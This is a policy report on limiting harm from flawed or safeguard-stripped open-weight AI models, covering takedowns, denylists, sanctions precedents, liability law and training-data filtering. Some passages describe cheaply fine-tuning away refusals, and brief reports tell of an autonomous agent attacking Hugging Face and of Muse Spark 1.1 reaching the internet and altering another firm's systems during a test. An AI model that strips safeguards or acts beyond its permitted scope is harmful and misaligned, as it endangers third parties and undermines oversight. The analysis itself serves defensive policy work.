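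A rough calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose that interest in a new model fades at a steady rate, with an average delay of τ days between its release and each download. If a hub removes the model after t days, and a share f of the people who would have downloaded it later find another copy, the removal prevents this share of all downloads:

P = (1 − f) e^(−t/τ)

If τ is 30 days and a fifth of the people who would have downloaded the model after its removal find a copy elsewhere (both numbers are invented), removal after one day prevents 77% of downloads. Removal after 30 days prevents 29%, and removal after 90 days prevents 4%. Someone who wants the model for a crime is more likely than others to look for another copy, so harm could fall less than downloads.

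### Other firms that can cut off access

A gateway here means a company, such as OpenRouter, that gives customers one account for many models and forwards each request to a provider that runs the chosen model. Gateways, clouds and the other firms in the table each see a different part of what happens, which limits how precisely they can act.

| Intermediary | What it usually sees | What it can cut off | What continues |
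|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requests and answers, unless encrypted, and which provider served them | A model, a provider or a customer | Direct access to the provider; private copies |
| Cloud | The customer's identity, payments and computing use | The rented machines | The same files on other hardware |
| Payment company | Transactions and the type of business | Card payments | Free downloads; payment in tokens |
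| App store | The app and its updates | New installations and updates | Installed copies; websites |
| Domain registrar | Who registered a web address | The address | The server, under another address |
| Token exchange | Its customers' identities and trades | Trading of a token on that exchange | The network; other exchanges |

A gateway can act most precisely, because it knows which model each customer is using and can usually read the request. It can drop one model, filter dangerous requests or block one customer. If a developer corrects a model's weights, the gateway can also send requests only to providers that have installed the new version, which gives providers who want its customers a reason to update. It can check which version a provider is running with a method such as Token-DiFR. A customer who dislikes the change can buy directly from a provider, which is easy for a programmer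 but less so for someone using an app built on the gateway.

Cloud companies know who rents a machine, but they don't normally look at which model it runs. In a safety emergency, they may be most useful for passing on warnings, for example to customers with exposed Ollama servers, whom an outside researcher may not be able to identify. A cloud company can also shut down a machine after a complaint, but the customer can then move the model elsewhere. Moving a very large model is harder because fewer companies rent out suitable hardware.

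In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler's app from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month and came back with a different host. Apple readmitted the app that spring after Parler agreed to hide from iPhone users any posts it classed as hateful. Apple had obtained something like a fix, but only for the version it distributed, because people could still see those posts on Parler's website.

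Domain registrars and token exchanges have less precise tools. A registrar that suspends a web address affects everything on the site, and the owner can register a new address the same day. An exchange that stops trading TAO could lower the token's price and so reduce what Bittensor's miners earn. But that would affect miners in every subnet, whatever models they served, and they could still sell their tokens on other exchanges.

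### Denylists for peer-to-peer storage

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a network in which many people's computers store and share files. IPFS calculates a file's address from its contents, whereas an ordinary web address identifies a location. Anyone with a copy can supply the file under the same address, so the address can still work after one copy is deleted.

Instead of deleting the file everywhere, operators can agree not to serve it. The organizations behind IPFS maintain a shared denylist called Bad Bits, which works in four steps:

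1. Someone reports an address, and the list's maintainers decide whether to include it.
2. They calculate a second fingerprint from the address and publish only that.
3. Operators who use the list download it.
4. When someone requests a file, the operator's software calculates the same fingerprint from the requested address and refuses the request if it finds a match.

The second fingerprint keeps the published list from serving as a directory of the worst material on the network. Readers can't use the list to find the files, but software that already has an address can check whether it is blocked. But outsiders can't easily review what the maintainers have blocked, so they have to trust the maintainers or test addresses one at a time.

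The denylist is most useful on public IPFS gateways, which are websites that let people fetch IPFS files with an ordinary browser. If the main gateways refuse a file, casual visitors lose access to it. People who run the IPFS software can still get the file from any computer that doesn't use the list. A denylist has the same problem as a patch, because each operator decides whether to install it.

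Changing a single byte of a file also gives it a new address. That edit takes seconds for a large model, and quantizing or fine-tuning the model has the same effect. Exact matching still catches unaltered copies. Civitai identified every model by such a fingerprint, and the archivists' website let people search by it. Hugging Face could have blocked every exact copy of a model Civitai had banned by checking new uploads against a list of the banned fingerprints. To catch altered copies, a hub would need to compare the weights themselves, as researchers have done to work out which models descend from which.

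The same approach could work for inference. In the Open Inference Market, a node could compare the digest in each job with a shared list and decline any job that matches. But if only a few nodes used the list, the customer's job would go to another node.

### How well removal deters people

The main argument for taking down a model stripped of its safeguards is that most people won't go to much trouble to get it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

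WNYC reports that removing a model's guardrails once took time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. Deleting a stripped model therefore hinders a competent attacker less than it once would have, particularly if the original model is still available. It may still stop people who don't know how to use the tools for removing guardrails. The requests that AI Forensics recorded came from people who only had to open a web page and upload a picture. Many of them would probably not install software and download a large model to get the same result, so suspending hosted applications should deter more people than deleting weights.

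Hugging Face took down one model and left similar ones up without explanation, so people who upload models can't tell what is allowed. Critics of removal can fairly call this arbitrary. The inconsistency is a reason to publish clear criteria and apply them consistently, but it doesn't show that the October removal was wrong.

The objection about legitimate research is stronger. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems with tens of thousands of actions. Forlini (2026) reports that the guardrails on American models hindered the company's defense, and that it used an open Chinese model instead. A defender in that position can't wait for a developer to loosen a model's filters. The episode supports keeping capable open models available, but it is weaker evidence for hosting models whose makers advertise them for attacks.

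Even specialists disagree about stripped models, as 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that such models are useful to defenders. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. None of them cites a count of who downloads the models, and Weidmann has an obvious interest in the demand being seen as legitimate.

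Removal also moves some demand elsewhere, as happened when the Civitai models reappeared on Hugging Face. This affects fixes as well as misuse. On a large hub, people can contact a model page's owner and post warnings in its discussion, and a scanner can examine the files. Often none of this is possible with a torrent. If a hub drives a model's harmless users to torrents, a later fix will be less likely to reach them.

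Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who worked out how refusals can be removed, wants something between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, and suggests studying ways to customize a model without removing all of its safeguards. Until such methods are available, a hub could restrict access to models stripped of their safeguards and check who is requesting them, instead of just having users click to accept a list of conditions. Security researchers could still get the files, but anyone the hub approved could repost them elsewhere.

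## What the law can order, and whom

Hugging Face and Civitai removed models without a court order, though payment companies had pressed Civitai to do so. A government can compel a removal, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. But an order achieves little unless the person who receives it can carry it out, and Hu and Rong argue that with decentralized AI there may be nobody who can.

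### Hu and Rong's argument for rules in protocols

An accountability gap arises when the authorities can't find anyone responsible for a system. This could happen if someone anonymously modified an open-weight model, ran it on machines rented through a token market and let it pay its own bills from a cryptocurrency wallet. An incapacitation gap arises when the responsible person is known but can't change the system. For example, the developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that strangers have downloaded.

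Hu and Rong think that ordinary regulation depends on four conditions. The authorities must be able to identify someone, detect a violation and claim jurisdiction, and that person's compliance must change what the system does. They point out that licences and pre-release safety tests require all this too, so regulating earlier doesn't remove the problem. That seems too pessimistic for most open-weight models, because until release the developer is usually a known company with the only copy.

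Hu and Rong propose instead putting rules into protocols, the technical specifications that machines must follow to take part in a network. Such rules would bind even participants who would disobey a law. They give two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain as early examples. ERC-8004 would create public registries of AI agents, and an agent outside them could not build a reputation or be found by customers. ERC-8183 would release payment for a job only after an evaluator had approved the work. An inference network could similarly withhold payment for answers from a withdrawn version of a model.

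Whoever writes such rules has a lot of power and may not be accountable to voters, so Hu and Rong set four conditions. The rules must be legitimate. Token votes provide little legitimacy because rich holders dominate them, few people vote and people without tokens have no say. The rules must also be contestable, for example through upgrades or expiry dates. They must be transparent, with a plain explanation of the choices behind the code. They must avoid domination, so that no designer, token holder or node operator can use them to exercise arbitrary power.

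The demand for contestability partly undercuts the rest of the argument. If people can change a protocol, a government can give those people orders. Hu and Rong accept this. They expect regulators to deal with a smaller group of "substrate-builders", such as chip makers and blockchain maintainers, instead of the anonymous people who run the models.

The approach also covers only those who use the protocol. Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents could move to a more permissive blockchain. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs no registry or payment contract.

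### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

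The contracts kept running, but far fewer people used them. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month, activity and the number of new users had both fallen by more than 90% on all three chains. Activity then stayed in the low hundreds of transactions a week on the two larger chains. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the weekly counts through June show no rebound, although the paper's abstract mentions a partial recovery.

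Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, found a smaller drop on Ethereum, about 72%. They also found that the money held in most pools rose above its earlier level, whereas Cristodaro and colleagues report that Ethereum's pools together lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Both could be right, because the one pool that didn't recover takes deposits of 100 ETH each and accounts for much of the total. A person hiding a modest sum could therefore still mix it with many other deposits.

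Hu and Rong attribute the fall in use of Tornado Cash to intermediaries. Several acted quickly. GitHub took down the project's code, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the dollars held at the sanctioned addresses. But the companies that bundle transactions into blocks (builders) and those that choose which block to add next to the blockchain (proposers) mostly did not exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of blocks containing them generally rose after the sanctions. The strongest reaction came from users, who risked penalties if they kept using it.

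*How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that the two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Money apparently wasn't the reason, since these blocks paid 15–23% less in fees. But the proposers depended on builders to include the transactions, and some large builders began leaving them out after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. From that month, one builder supplied nearly all the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions that the two proposers accepted.

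A similar ban on an AI model would probably deter many ordinary users and companies too. But when a ban drives people away from a mixer, it also makes the mixer less useful to those who stay, because a smaller crowd hides each user less well. A downloaded model works equally well however many people use it, so a ban would not have this extra effect.

### Unchangeable contracts and their developers

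Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions, which the Treasury had imposed under a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that property must be something a person can own. A 2020 ceremony with more than 1,100 participants had permanently removed the developers' control over at least 20 contracts, and since then nobody had been able to change them or keep anyone from using them. The court concluded that nobody owned those contracts, so the Treasury could not block them.

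The court treated contracts differently if the developers could still change them, because the developers could disconnect those contracts to comply with sanctions. Keeping the power to repair a contract therefore also leaves the government something to sanction. This creates an awkward incentive for developers to give up that power, since doing so may leave nothing to sanction.

The ruling interprets one statute, which the judges noted Congress could update. The ruling also wouldn't protect most copies of a model, since a company controls the weights files on its servers. It matters more for a token market whose payment contract nobody can change.

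Governments can still prosecute the people who wrote the code. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a Tornado Cash co-founder, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In 2025 a US jury convicted another co-founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions (The Record, *Tornado Cash cofounder dodges money laundering conviction, found guilty of lesser charge*).

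Storm's lawyers argued that the developers could not control how people used the contracts. Prosecutors replied that the developers had kept operating and promoting a service after learning that criminals used it, and had made over $12 million from it. According to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), by the industry advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, prosecutors asked in March 2026 for an October retrial on the two undecided charges, and Storm had also asked the judge to overturn his conviction.

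Courts have found it easier to hold someone responsible when a mixer has a clear operator. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. If courts treat AI similarly, a company that runs a network's website, promotes it and collects fees faces more legal risk than a researcher who only uploads a model. But punishing either would not repair any copy of the model.

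### Liability of token holders

Many blockchain projects are run by the people who hold their tokens, who vote on decisions, rather than by a company. Such a project is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. US courts have begun to decide whether token holders are liable when something goes wrong.

In an early case, users of the bZx DAO who lost money in a hack accused the organization of negligent security. They argued that bZx was a general partnership, a business whose partners are each personally liable for its debts, and that everyone with a voting token was a partner. In 2023 a federal court let the claim proceed (Goodwin, *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible*, 2023).

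bZx had by then moved its users to a successor, Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued Ooki as an unincorporated association and won in June 2023. The court imposed a penalty of about $640,000 and ordered the DAO to take down its website. Nobody defended Ooki, so the case is weak evidence of what a court would decide after a full argument.

A company called Dolphin CL argued in court on behalf of the Lido DAO, which pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards. It said Lido was only software. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, the judge was unpersuaded, partly because Lido had about 70 employees. In November 2024 the court found that an investor named Samuels had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership.

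The court kept three large investment firms in the case because Samuels alleged that they took part in running Lido. It dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint described no such role for it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains. This was only an early ruling, and at that stage a court takes the plaintiff's account as true. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* concludes that holders who actively participate in governance may be personally liable.

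Making only active participants liable could discourage safety fixes. Suppose the holders of a model network's token vote on replacing a flawed model. Those who study the proposal and vote might become partners, while those who ignore it might not. A small holder could be liable for harm they voted to prevent. The threat of liability is more useful against a few large holders or a founding team, who can get a change through. It also gives them a reason to set up a proper company, which would limit their losses and give regulators someone to contact.

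### What the statutes require

Several newer laws apply to AI models or to the software that runs them. The table lists the main duties for each group.

| Who | Law | What they must do | When | Does it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | EU AI Act | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the European Commission requires it | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; the Commission sets the deadline | Only if the people who have them cooperate |
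| People who modify models | EU AI Act | Take on a developer's duties for the change, if it is large enough | From the release of the modified model | No |
| Licensors | California SB 942 | Revoke the licence of anyone who disables the labeling of AI content | Within 96 hours of finding out, since August 2, 2026 | Yes, on paper: that licensee must stop using the system |
| Model hubs | California AB 853 | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to label their output | From January 1, 2027 | No |
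| Makers of serving software | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited flaws and supply security updates | Reporting since September 11, 2026; the rest from December 11, 2027 | The update does, if the owner accepts it |
| Makers of serving software and some models | EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom a defective product harms | For products put on the market after December 9, 2026 | Not copies already on the market by then |
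| Users | UK crime and policing legislation | Not possess a model made to produce child abuse images | For as long as they have the model | Yes |

### Developers

The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to do almost anything it could do about a flaw. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can hold talks with the developer first and make any resulting promises binding. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

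The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to" get an AI system back, take it out of service or disable it, though this definition was written for systems rather than models. If the developer of an open-weight model is ordered to recall it, the developer can ask people to delete the old file but can't make them, and a larger fine wouldn't change that. The power to order a recall would work much better on a hosted model or before a release.

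The Act also excuses developers from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

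A licence can also be too restrictive to qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences whose limits depend on the number of users, and Meta's Llama licence requires separate permission from companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

Developers that released a model before August 2, 2025, have more time to comply, until August 2, 2027. The later deadline covers most versions of Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, the families that SentinelLABS and Censys found most often on exposed computers.

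Developers can't easily monitor open models after release, so the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on a model (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A developer that followed this advice would at least tell those people about a flaw.

### People who modify models

Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses one-third as much computing as training the original model did. The modifier is then responsible only for the change.

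Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites research in which about an hour of training on 100 examples, using a consumer graphics card, made Llama 2 answer nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a modifier would reach the one-third threshold after about 670 billion. Assuming 500 tokens per example, ten passes through the 100 examples would total 500,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

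The rule makes sense for deciding who should write documentation, but it leaves out the people whose changes weaken safety most. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones. The study also counted 8,608 repositories of models probably modified to weaken their safeguards. The most popular 5% of the accounts that published them received over 60% of the downloads.

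A law that held these publishers responsible for what they release would therefore need to reach relatively few accounts to affect most downloads. But some account holders are anonymous or live abroad, and other publishers could take their place.

The Product Liability Directive has a broader test. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and offers it commercially can be liable as its manufacturer. A company that sold a chatbot with its refusals removed might have to compensate someone the chatbot injured. A hobbyist who posted the same model for free would probably be exempt.

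### Hubs and licensors

California's two laws concern the labeling of AI-generated images, video and audio. SB 942 applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. If such a company licenses its system to others, the contract must require them to preserve the system's ability to label its output. Once the company knows that a licensee has disabled this ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the license, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The laws would not help with a language model that gives dangerous answers, but legislators could use the same approach for other safeguards.

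In principle, this applies to a copy on someone else's computer, but the company has to find out who disabled the labels, which is hard if it never knew who downloaded the file. Many open models also come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. A developer that expected to need the power to revoke permission would have to choose another licence before release. Even a strict licence may have little effect. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

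Under AB 853, a website that lets Californians download a model's weights or source code can't knowingly offer a model that doesn't label its output. The law doesn't clearly require the site to test every upload, but once someone shows the site that a model's output is unlabeled, the site has to get the model repaired or stop offering it. Similarly, under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host loses its legal protection if it learns of illegal content of any kind and doesn't remove it promptly.

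The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the person's consent. The duty covers the image and identical copies, but not any AI model used to make it.

### Makers of serving software

The EU Cyber Resilience Act addresses several things that went wrong with Ollama in 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72. It must also tell affected users. From December 2027 it will have to provide a working contact for reports, free security updates and a public description of each flaw it fixes. Release notes that leave out a security fix, as Ollama's did for Bleeding Llama, would not meet that last requirement. Where feasible, the manufacturer must also release security fixes separately from new features.

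Manufacturers will normally have to provide updates for at least five years. Where automatic updates are suitable, they must be on by default, but users must be able to refuse them. The Act therefore improves the distribution of updates but lets the owner decide whether to install them.

Free software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Ollama's maker also sells a cloud service, so it probably counts as a manufacturer. A foundation that supports an open-source project has lighter duties and doesn't face fines.

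It is less clear whether the Act covers a weights file. The Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code uses. Even if a court accepted weights as part of a product, the Act's duties concern weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Those would include a flaw that lets hidden text take over a company's AI agent, but not a model's tendency to help its own user commit fraud.

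The Product Liability Directive gives companies a financial reason to keep issuing fixes. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer that doesn't supply a necessary security update can be liable if someone is hurt as a result. The preamble makes an exception for cases where the owner doesn't install an update the manufacturer supplied. Only injured individuals can claim, not companies, and the directive gives no one the power to order a repair. It also exempts software that people develop and share outside a commercial activity.

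### Users

None of these laws requires ordinary users to install a fix. Legislation that the UK government introduced in February 2025 instead makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model made or adapted to create sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A later amendment lets the government authorize developers and child-protection groups to test models for this ability, since testing could otherwise break the law.

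A ban on possession covers copies that no developer or hub can reach. It gives each owner a reason to delete their copy, even when no one else knows where it is. But the police usually find a private copy only when they already have grounds to search someone's computer.

The offence is also limited to models made or adapted to produce such pictures. It does not cover a general image model that can produce them because of poor safeguards. Extending the ban to every model with a serious safety flaw would make many people criminals for not following security news. A wider ban could be fair only if there were a public list of banned versions and people had time to replace them.

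### The US debate over dangerous open weights

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association in response to officials' talk of restricting Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test them like any others and bar those that fail.

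MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting version 1.2 skip the tests because of that plan.

Critics object that anyone can strip an open model's safeguards, so the tested version isn't the one criminals will use. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or copying their abilities into another model. This reply is weak because a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data and stop the customer. It would be better to test an open model both with and without its refusals.

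The other dispute is whether anyone could enforce a ban. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy responds that people would still have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud such as Amazon's, and US law applies to both. The model might survive underground, but most companies would avoid it, as they avoid other things on the dark web.

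The evidence from Tornado Cash supports MacCarthy's claim about ordinary users. Commercial services may also avoid stripped models already, since in October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter. But "have to" is too strong, because people can share weights by torrent, and more than half of the modified models in that study came in a format designed for consumer hardware. A ban would be most effective against very large models, which few people can run without renting machines.

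MacCarthy recognizes that foreign hosts are the main difficulty, because a hub or cloud abroad could still offer a model that a US hub had removed. He proposes cooperation with China, which has worked with the United States against child abuse networks and online scams. He would also require any model sold in the United States to meet US safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to follow them. China regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, but it might not consider the same models dangerous as the United States does. The threat of losing US sales would also put little pressure on a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States.

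### Removing files from strangers' machines

A government can also change private computers itself. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft didn't patch until March 2. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them get back in. Weeks after the patches came out, hundreds of US servers still had the shells. In April, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove them without first asking the owners.

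The FBI connected to each shell with the hackers' own password, copied it as evidence and sent the server a command to delete only that file. It did not install Microsoft's patches or look for other malicious programs. Afterward, it tried to email the owners or asked their internet providers to notify them. The operation removed the shells from hundreds of machines, but any server still without the patches remained open to a new attack.

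The FBI has since done this on a larger scale. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the bureau had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 US computers, again with court approval.

Some of the exposed Ollama servers would be technically easy to change in the same way, because Ollama's interface lets anyone who can reach it delete a model or download another, normally without a password. An agency could in principle replace a flawed model with a corrected one on thousands of computers. It could not reach a laptop that accepts no outside connections, and an owner could download the old version again.

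The legal basis is a harder problem. US rules allow a single warrant to cover computers in many districts if hackers have damaged them. The owners of the Exchange servers were victims, and almost none of them would have wanted to keep the shells. But someone who downloaded Llama chose to have it and has broken no law by keeping it. Replacing the model could also break that person's software or make it refuse legitimate requests. The FBI avoided such harm in 2021 by deleting only files that the hackers had added.

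The 2021 operation is a much closer precedent for a model that an intruder installed. If a criminal, or an AI agent acting on its own, copied a model's weights onto hacked servers and ran it, a court could treat those files much like the web shells. Deleting them would return the machines to their owners' control. But a US warrant would not authorize the FBI to change servers in other countries, where most of the exposed Ollama hosts are.

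## Protection that does not depend on fixing deployed models

Courts can't reach most of the computers that run open-weight models, and many owners will never install a fix voluntarily. Two kinds of protection don't need the cooperation of anyone who runs a copy. Before release, a developer can limit the harm by controlling what a model learns and who gets its weights. After release, other people can strengthen whatever someone might use the model to attack.

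### Deep Ignorance

Anyone with a model's weights can easily undo its refusal training, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full set of 550 billion tokens and others on a version without biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

Their full filter works in three steps:

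1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. About 92% of the main training set passed at this point.
3. A small classifier reads the rest and removes the documents it considers dangerous.

For the main training set, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the third step and removed everything the blocklist caught, including a lot of harmless biology. They used the classifier only for one version of the final training stage, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

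It is hard to measure what a model doesn't know. The usual test for this subject, WMDP-Bio, is multiple choice, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't measurably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense.

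The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. Circuit breaking, one such method, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models.

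Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what it never learned, though a person could often find the same passage without the model. Adding circuit breaking prevented the models from using the supplied passage, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

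Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text can still be toxic, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Writing a fraudulent email doesn't require it either, so filtering would do little about many of the flaws that refusal updates address.

### What it costs to restore the missing knowledge

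Running 10,000 training steps costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and expect the text to be the obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are deliberately fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make.

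Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, a field where the data is mostly public. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering them out made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size.

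Training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. If the cost grew in proportion to size, retraining a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000. That is a crude extrapolation from one family of models, but it suggests that filtering alone won't stop a well-funded group that has the data.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the best evidence in favor of filtering. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a useful article could stay in the training data without its dangerous phrases. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.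 Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30.

The factor of 7,000 applies to training from scratch, not to restoring the knowledge afterward. Rathi and Radford found their filter about ten times as robust to further training as a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They also found that a filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it properly.

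Filtering therefore looks most useful where the removed material is rare and takes expertise to collect. For viruses, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling who can get the data. In their tests, leaving out some virus families had little effect on the model's performance on the others, so restricting data on a few dangerous families might not harm most research.

### Training a model to resist changes

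According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a developer that filters its training data either leaves some dangerous text in or throws useful text out. The paper proposes instead to direct dangerous knowledge into a dedicated part of the weights during training and erase that part afterward. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a similar method that came close to the results of filtering in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With such a method, a developer could publish the weights without the dangerous part and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved biologists.

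Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to make the forbidden subject hard to learn later. Training works by calculating, for each weight, how a small change would affect the model's errors. This slope is the gradient, and if it is zero, the weight stays as it is. Many models pass their internal values through a function similar to

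ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

which is flat wherever x is negative. Li and colleagues push the values that forbidden material produces below zero, so that training on such material has almost no slope to follow. In their experiments on several families of models, this resisted later training better than earlier unlearning methods did.

It is too early to rely on defenses meant to withstand further training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people who design these defenses often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. The claims are hard to compare because testing methods differ, so *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models.

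### Testing the model that people could make

Testing an open-weight model's refusals gives little information about what the model can do after someone removes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends that auditors get the weights, retrain the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, and measure what it can do. The institute considers these audits and the choice of training data two of the most important safety measures for open-weight models.

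Few developers test their models this way. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

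Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard changes as new models become available. If every developer compares its model with those already available, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but developers and governments would have to agree on it.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas, which the table summarizes.

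| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter many languages, media and model sizes; which dangerous abilities a model can develop from harmless data |
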